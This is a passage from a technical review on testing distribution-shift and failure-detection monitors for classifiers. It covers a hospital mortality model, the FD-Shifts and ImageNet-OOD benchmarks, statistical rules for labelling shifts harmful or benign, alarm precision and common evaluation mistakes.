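The monitor did not detect some obvious changes, such as two hospitals' switch to a more sensitive version of troponin, a blood test for heart damage. It also detected no shift for the pandemic period as a whole, although the moving window detected one in April 2020, during the first wave. The monitor did detect changes in how often one hospital ordered two other blood tests. After those changes, AUROC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease. One of the two changes also lowered AUROC by 0.26 for patients with diseases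 of the nervous system.

The direction of transfer also mattered. Moving models from academic to community hospitals produced no shift, but the reverse did. With that shift, AUROC fell by 0.05 for patients aged 65 or over. For younger patients, AUROC rose by 0.07, but a measure that gives more weight to finding the rare deaths fell by 0.26. Whether the shift was harmful to younger patients therefore depends on which measure the hospital had chosen beforehand.

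Subasri and colleagues report that the detected shifts reduced at least one performance measure. They selected scenarios they expected might be harmful, so this result doesn't show that the monitor ignores harmless shifts. A convincing test would also include many real but harmless shifts and count the alarms they trigger.

They also used the alarm to trigger retraining, which worked better than retraining at fixed intervals. During the pandemic, it also beat leaving the model unchanged, by a reported 0.44 in AUROC. A gain of that size is hard to believe. AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have scored at most 0.56, yet the original model scored between 0.75 and 0.87 on the diagnostic groups for which they give figures. The updates may well have helped, but the reported gain is not a reliable measure of how much.

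The best settings included a significance threshold of 1%. Even if nothing had changed, daily tests at that threshold would have raised an alarm on five or six of the simulation's 550 days, and each alarm could have triggered an unnecessary update. Updating also carried risks, since longer training made the model forget earlier patterns, and fine-tuning on more data from community hospitals steadily worsened performance at academic ones. These results favour checking the model's performance on labelled data after an alarm and before retraining. The labels record whether patients died within two weeks, so they are available fairly soon, and the updates in the study had to wait for them anyway, although Subasri and colleagues consider it impractical to wait for measured deterioration.

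The study replayed old records, so no clinician received or responded to an alarm. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, a 2024 study of retinal photographs from California, was also a retrospective simulation. It recommends that manufacturers try such detectors on recorded shifts from a system already in use before relying on them in live surveillance.

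## Testing a monitor before relying on it

Recorded shifts can show whether a monitor separates harmful from harmless change only if they include both. To test a classifier's monitor, an operator needs labelled examples of unshifted inputs the classifier gets right, unshifted inputs it gets wrong, shifted inputs it gets right, shifted inputs it gets wrong, and inputs from new classes. The operator has to sort the inputs again after any retraining, because the retrained classifier makes different errors.

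### What each group of inputs reveals

The table shows invented results for two failure monitors. Monitor A reacts mainly to unfamiliar appearance and monitor B to low confidence.

| Test inputs | Correct response | Alarms from A | Alarms from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unshifted, answered correctly | Silence | 5% | 5% |
| Unshifted, answered wrongly | Alarm | 10% | 60% |
| Shifted, answered correctly | Silence | 80% | 15% |
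| Shifted, answered wrongly | Alarm | 90% | 70% |
| New classes | Alarm | 90% | 60% |

A standard test of novelty detection uses unshifted inputs and new classes. A is clearly better than B on that test, since it detects more new classes with the same false-alarm rate on correctly answered inputs. It is still better when errors on shifted inputs are added. A's weaknesses appear only in the other two groups. It misses nine in ten errors on familiar inputs, and it would reject four in five correct predictions after a harmless change of lighting. *Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection* grades its scores this way, counting correct predictions under covariate shift as ones to accept.

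For a stand-alone anomaly detector, the equivalent groups are good and defective parts under the usual conditions, good and defective parts under changed conditions, and types of defect not seen during development. The operator should set the threshold before testing under changed conditions and leave it unchanged, or the test will not reveal a rise in false alarms.

Monitors of batches or streams need whole shifts as test cases, along with controls in which nothing changes. In Leong's experiment, for example, one monitor caught every shift but also raised false alarms on the matching unshifted streams.

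### Benign shifts need their own column

A monitor that always raises an alarm detects every harmful shift. In the evaluation of CALD, the two-sample tests and the nearest-neighbour score almost always raised an alarm, but this was visible only in the column for benign shifts. An average over all shifts would have partly hidden the problem.

In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), three standard shift tests raised alarms on all eight prediction tasks in the main case study, including tasks where set coverage stayed high. The strength of the detected shift had a correlation of at most 0.19 with the loss of set coverage. Eight tasks are too few to measure a correlation precisely, but tests that raise alarms on every task cannot identify which tasks have lost coverage.

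The harmless shifts in the test should be as large as the harmful ones. Nguyen and colleagues simulated two-dimensional data in which they could vary a shift's harm and size separately. CALD hardly reacted to a harmless shift of 0.7 standard deviations in the inputs, but it raised alarms for harmless shifts of 2.1 and 7.1. Testing only the smallest shift would have made CALD seem insensitive to harmless shifts.

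The number of separate shifts matters as well as the number of inputs. Ten thousand images taken under one new lamp test the monitor on only one shift. If a monitor raises no alarm on seven randomly chosen benign shifts, it could still raise alarms on up to 35% of such shifts, at 95% confidence.

### A common test for failure detection

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, made an influential case for testing monitors against a classifier's real errors. Several research fields claimed to detect such errors, but each had its own tests and rarely compared its methods with those of the others. Jaeger and colleagues set three requirements:

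1. A single measure should apply to any confidence score and include the score's effect on the classifier's accuracy.
2. The test should cover a realistic range of causes of failure, including covariate shifts.
3. If the purpose is to detect a classifier's errors, the test should use those errors as its labels, not whether an input is an outlier.

The first requirement matters because some scoring methods change the classifier. ConfidNet trains an additional network to estimate the probability of the correct class. On CIFAR-100, it ranked errors better than a rival that averages softmax outputs over 50 runs with random parts of the network switched off. But the rival's training made the classifier more accurate. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) reflects both ranking and accuracy, and lower is better. The rival's AURC was 67.0 per thousand, compared with 72.7 for ConfidNet.

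The FD-Shifts benchmark compared 13 scores on six image datasets, including wildlife photographs and tissue slides. The tests covered unshifted images, unfamiliar subclasses of known classes (such as a new breed of ape), 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths, and new classes. The table gives AURC per thousand (lower is better) for a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100.

| Test images | MSP | Mahalanobis |
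|---|---|---|
| Unshifted | 14.2 | 21.4 |
| Unfamiliar subclasses | 70.0 | 158 |
| Corrupted | 69.0 | 83.4 |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 238 | 219 |
| New classes from Tiny ImageNet | 255 | 222 |
| House numbers | 456 | 470 |

Across the benchmark, no published method consistently beat softmax confidence, whether taken from a single run or averaged over several. Softmax scores were best or close to best on everything except new classes. Mahalanobis distance did better on two of the three sets of new classes and worse everywhere else.

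Jaeger and colleagues also found that rounding can make MSP look worse than it is, because very high confidences round to exactly 1 and can no longer be ranked against each other. On CIFAR-10 with the vision transformer, MSP's AUROC for detecting errors was 0.859 with the usual 32-bit numbers and 0.949 with 64-bit numbers. A new score could therefore appear to beat MSP by nine points only because the MSP confidences were rounded.

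Later work largely confirmed the finding, although Traub and colleagues, from the same research group, replaced AURC with AUGRC. *OODBench* (2026) describes the field as gradually moving from detecting new classes to detecting failures.

*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) tested whether a prediction that survives small changes to the image, such as a slight rotation, is more likely to be right. In 201 evaluations, this consistency score was worse than MSP at detecting errors on clean images for every family of models. For one family, its AUROC was 0.057 lower, and it took 8 to 15 times as much computation. A prediction can flip only if the change closes the gap between the top two logits, and the original output already contains that gap. Consistency was more useful when confidence was misleading. It separated attacked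 images from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.37 for MSP.

In a single run on a ten-class problem in *ShiftGuard* (2026), adding a feature distance to a combination of two confidence scores lowered the AUROC for detecting errors from 0.923 to 0.881. CANARY, which almost never did worse than MSP in its own tests, shows that features can help a little if they are added to the score carefully.

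### Separating new classes from new appearances

Many collections of new-class images come from different sources than the training data, so a detector can score well by reacting to a change of style or framing. *ImageNet-OOD* was an attempt to remove that difference by taking images from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet's thousand classes were drawn.

The researchers removed every class that contains a known class or falls within one, such as "frozen dessert", which contains "ice cream". They also removed classes that people confuse by eye, such as violas and violins, and removed all living things because their labels overlap inconsistently. After about 20 hours of manual selection and a six-hour review, 31,807 images in 637 classes remained.

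The table gives AUROC averaged over 13 networks. The first two columns measure how well each score separates new classes from ordinary ImageNet photographs, and the third measures how well it separates the new classes in ImageNet-OOD from artistic renditions of known classes. The last column measures failure detection on ImageNet and ImageNet-OOD together. Max-Logit is the largest logit, ViM combines energy with a feature residual, and ASH-B simplifies the network's features before scoring.

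| Score | New classes, OpenImage-O | New classes, ImageNet-OOD | New classes against renditions | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6% | 79.8% | 48.0% | 86.9% |
| Max-Logit | 87.9% | 80.5% | 40.4% | 84.1% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 79.9% | 38.9% | 83.1% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% | 35.9% | 82.5% |
| ASH-B | 90.1% | 79.5% | 46.2% | 81.0% |

On OpenImage-O, an older set from another source, ASH-B beat MSP by 5.5 points. On ImageNet-OOD, ASH-B scored slightly below MSP, and no detector beat MSP by a full point. Every score in the third column is below 50%, so each detector usually gave a higher anomaly score to a rendition of a known class than to a photograph of a new class.

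Two further experiments support the conclusion that these detectors react more to appearance than to new classes. In one, zooming in on an ostrich left the classifier 98% confident in the correct answer, but ViM went from rating the picture as more familiar than 99% of the new-class images to more familiar than only 62%. In the other, the detectors ran on networks with random weights, which have learned no classes. They still tended to rate blurred images as foreign and noisy ones as familiar, while their detection of new classes stayed near chance.

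The failure column also shows why a test needs to include errors on unshifted data. Max-Logit was slightly better than MSP at detecting new classes but 2.8 points worse at detecting failures. The two methods ranked the new-class images almost identically, and Max-Logit's apparent advantage came from giving higher scores to ImageNet photographs that the classifier had misclassified. This improves the result on a novelty test but worsens it on an error test.

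Later tests vary the two kinds of change more systematically. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) grades images by how far their class and their appearance depart from the training data. Most detectors' AUROC rose by nearly 40% from the smallest change of class to the largest, and detectors did best when the change of class was large and the change of appearance small. The test by Noda and colleagues removed style as a clue. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses a harder test that alters every known-class image and leaves the new classes unaltered, so any detector that relies on style will tend to score the known classes as more anomalous than the new ones.

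None of these has become the standard. In 2026, Dai and colleagues still used OpenImage-O and other collections that *ImageNet-OOD* criticises for hidden changes of appearance, although they also ran the full-spectrum test. The *ImageNet-OOD* dataset contains no living things, so it cannot be used to test how a detector handles a new species.

### When a drop in accuracy counts as harm

Sorting test shifts into harmful and benign requires a rule for accuracy drops that could be due to chance. Suppose an operator measures accuracy on N inputs before a shift and N after it. If the true accuracy has not changed, Hoeffding's inequality gives

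P(observed drop > Δ) ≤ exp(−NΔ²).

Setting the right-hand side to 5% and solving for Δ gives

Δ = √(ln 20 / N).

With 1,280 inputs on each side, the margin is √(2.996/1,280), or about 4.8 percentage points. This is wider than the four points given earlier for 1,000 images because that figure was calculated as if the original accuracy were known.

Nguyen and colleagues used this cut-off to label shifts harmful or benign when they tested CALD. It is reasonable to call a larger drop harmful if any real loss counts as harm, but a smaller drop may also be real, so it should not be labelled benign. On CelebA, a collection of face photographs, they labelled a shift benign even though accuracy fell from 95.2% to 90.8%, nearly doubling the error rate. The Hoeffding bound is too loose at such high accuracy to confirm this loss. An ordinary test of two proportions puts the drop at more than four standard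 errors, if the sampled images were independent.

The rule also makes the label depend on sample size. With 12,800 inputs on each side, the cut-off would be 1.5 points, and four of the seven "benign" datasets would be labeled harmful if their accuracy drops stayed the same. The labels are based on published accuracy figures for TabPFN, but they are also used to grade alarms about TabICL, which may have lost more or less accuracy.

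A better rule starts from the operator's tolerance and allows three outcomes. Let d be the observed drop, m the sampling margin and ε the tolerance. The shift is

harmful if d − m > ε,

benign if d + m < ε,

and undecided otherwise. With a tolerance of five points and the Hoeffding margin of 4.8, a shift would be harmful only if accuracy fell by more than 9.8 points and benign only if it fell by less than 0.2. For a model with an error rate of about 5%, the usual normal approximation gives a margin of about 1.4 points, which narrows the undecided range to drops between 3.6 and 6.4 points.

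Medical researchers call the second check a non-inferiority test, and *Analysis of two Binomial Proportions in Non-inferiority Confirmatory Trials* (2022) compares several formulas for it. With a tolerance of two points and an error rate of 5%, an operator needs about 1,500 labelled inputs on each side for an 80% chance of confirming that a truly harmless shift is benign. The test should leave undecided shifts out of both columns or report them separately.

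### How many alarms would be right

The share of a monitor's alarms that are correct also depends on how common each kind of input is. Suppose a system receives 10,000 inputs a day, of which 100 come from a harmful shift and 2,000 from benign shifts. The monitor flags 95% of the harmful group and 5% of the unshifted inputs. The table compares two false-alarm rates on the benign group.

| Inputs | Number a day | Alarms if it flags 60% of benign inputs | Alarms if it flags 10% |
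|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful shift | 100 | 95 | 95 |
| Benign shift | 2,000 | 1,200 | 200 |
| Unshifted | 7,900 | 395 | 395 |
| All | 10,000 | 1,690 | 690 |
| Share of alarms that are right | | 5.6% | 13.8% |

When the monitor flags 60% of benign shifted inputs, about 17 in 18 alarms are false. Detecting every harmful input would raise the share of correct alarms only from 5.6% to 5.9%. Cutting the rate on benign shifted inputs to 10% would more than double the share, but most of the remaining false alarms would come from unshifted inputs. Reducing the rate on unshifted inputs from 5% to 1% as well would bring the share to 25%. For half the alarms to be correct, the monitor could raise only 95 false alarms a day, for instance by flagging 0.5% of unshifted inputs and 2.8% of benign shifted ones.

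The results would look very different on a test set with equal numbers from the three groups, where 59% of the alarms would be right at the 60% rate. A test report should therefore give the three rates separately, so that operators can apply them to their own mix of inputs. That mix can also change suddenly. If a new lamp changes every image harmlessly, a monitor that flags 60% of benign inputs will raise 6,000 alarms that day.

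### Four common mistakes and their signs

One mistake is to tune a monitor on the shifts later used to test it. The usual sign is that a setting differs between test datasets, or that the report names no separate data for choosing it. The danger is that gains from tuning may not carry over to other shifts. Kalita and Singh's consistency score, for example, helped under noise but not under kinds of shift absent from training. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) uses a sounder procedure, fitting its combined scores on 3,080 patients and testing them on 3,081 others and at outside hospitals.

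Test results for semantic and covariate shift are often combined into a single average labelled "OOD", which can hide a monitor's weaknesses. A monitor that detects 90% of new classes and 10% of errors under covariate shift has the same average as one that detects half of each, but it would be a poor choice for a factory where the lighting changes and the products stay the same. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) reports the two kinds of shift in separate columns beside the overall result.

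Comparisons across different benchmarks are also unreliable. A table may contain such comparisons if it takes each method's figure from a different paper or doesn't name the network and datasets used for each figure. In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026), three shift tests all detected combined changes in images and labels 100% of the time on handwritten digits, but only about 60% of the time on CIFAR-10, with 1,000 samples in both cases. This difference between datasets was far larger than most published differences between methods.

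The last mistake is to test only on synthetic corruption, such as added blur, noise or changes in contrast. *TASTE* (2026) reports that detection results vary substantially between types of corruption and between corruption and other shifts. In the FD-Shifts results above, Mahalanobis distance had an AURC 21% higher than MSP's on corrupted images but more than twice as high as MSP's on unfamiliar subclasses. A test on corruption alone would have missed most of that weakness. Operators can collect natural shifts by keeping a labelled sample from each season, site and device, including periods when nothing went wrong.
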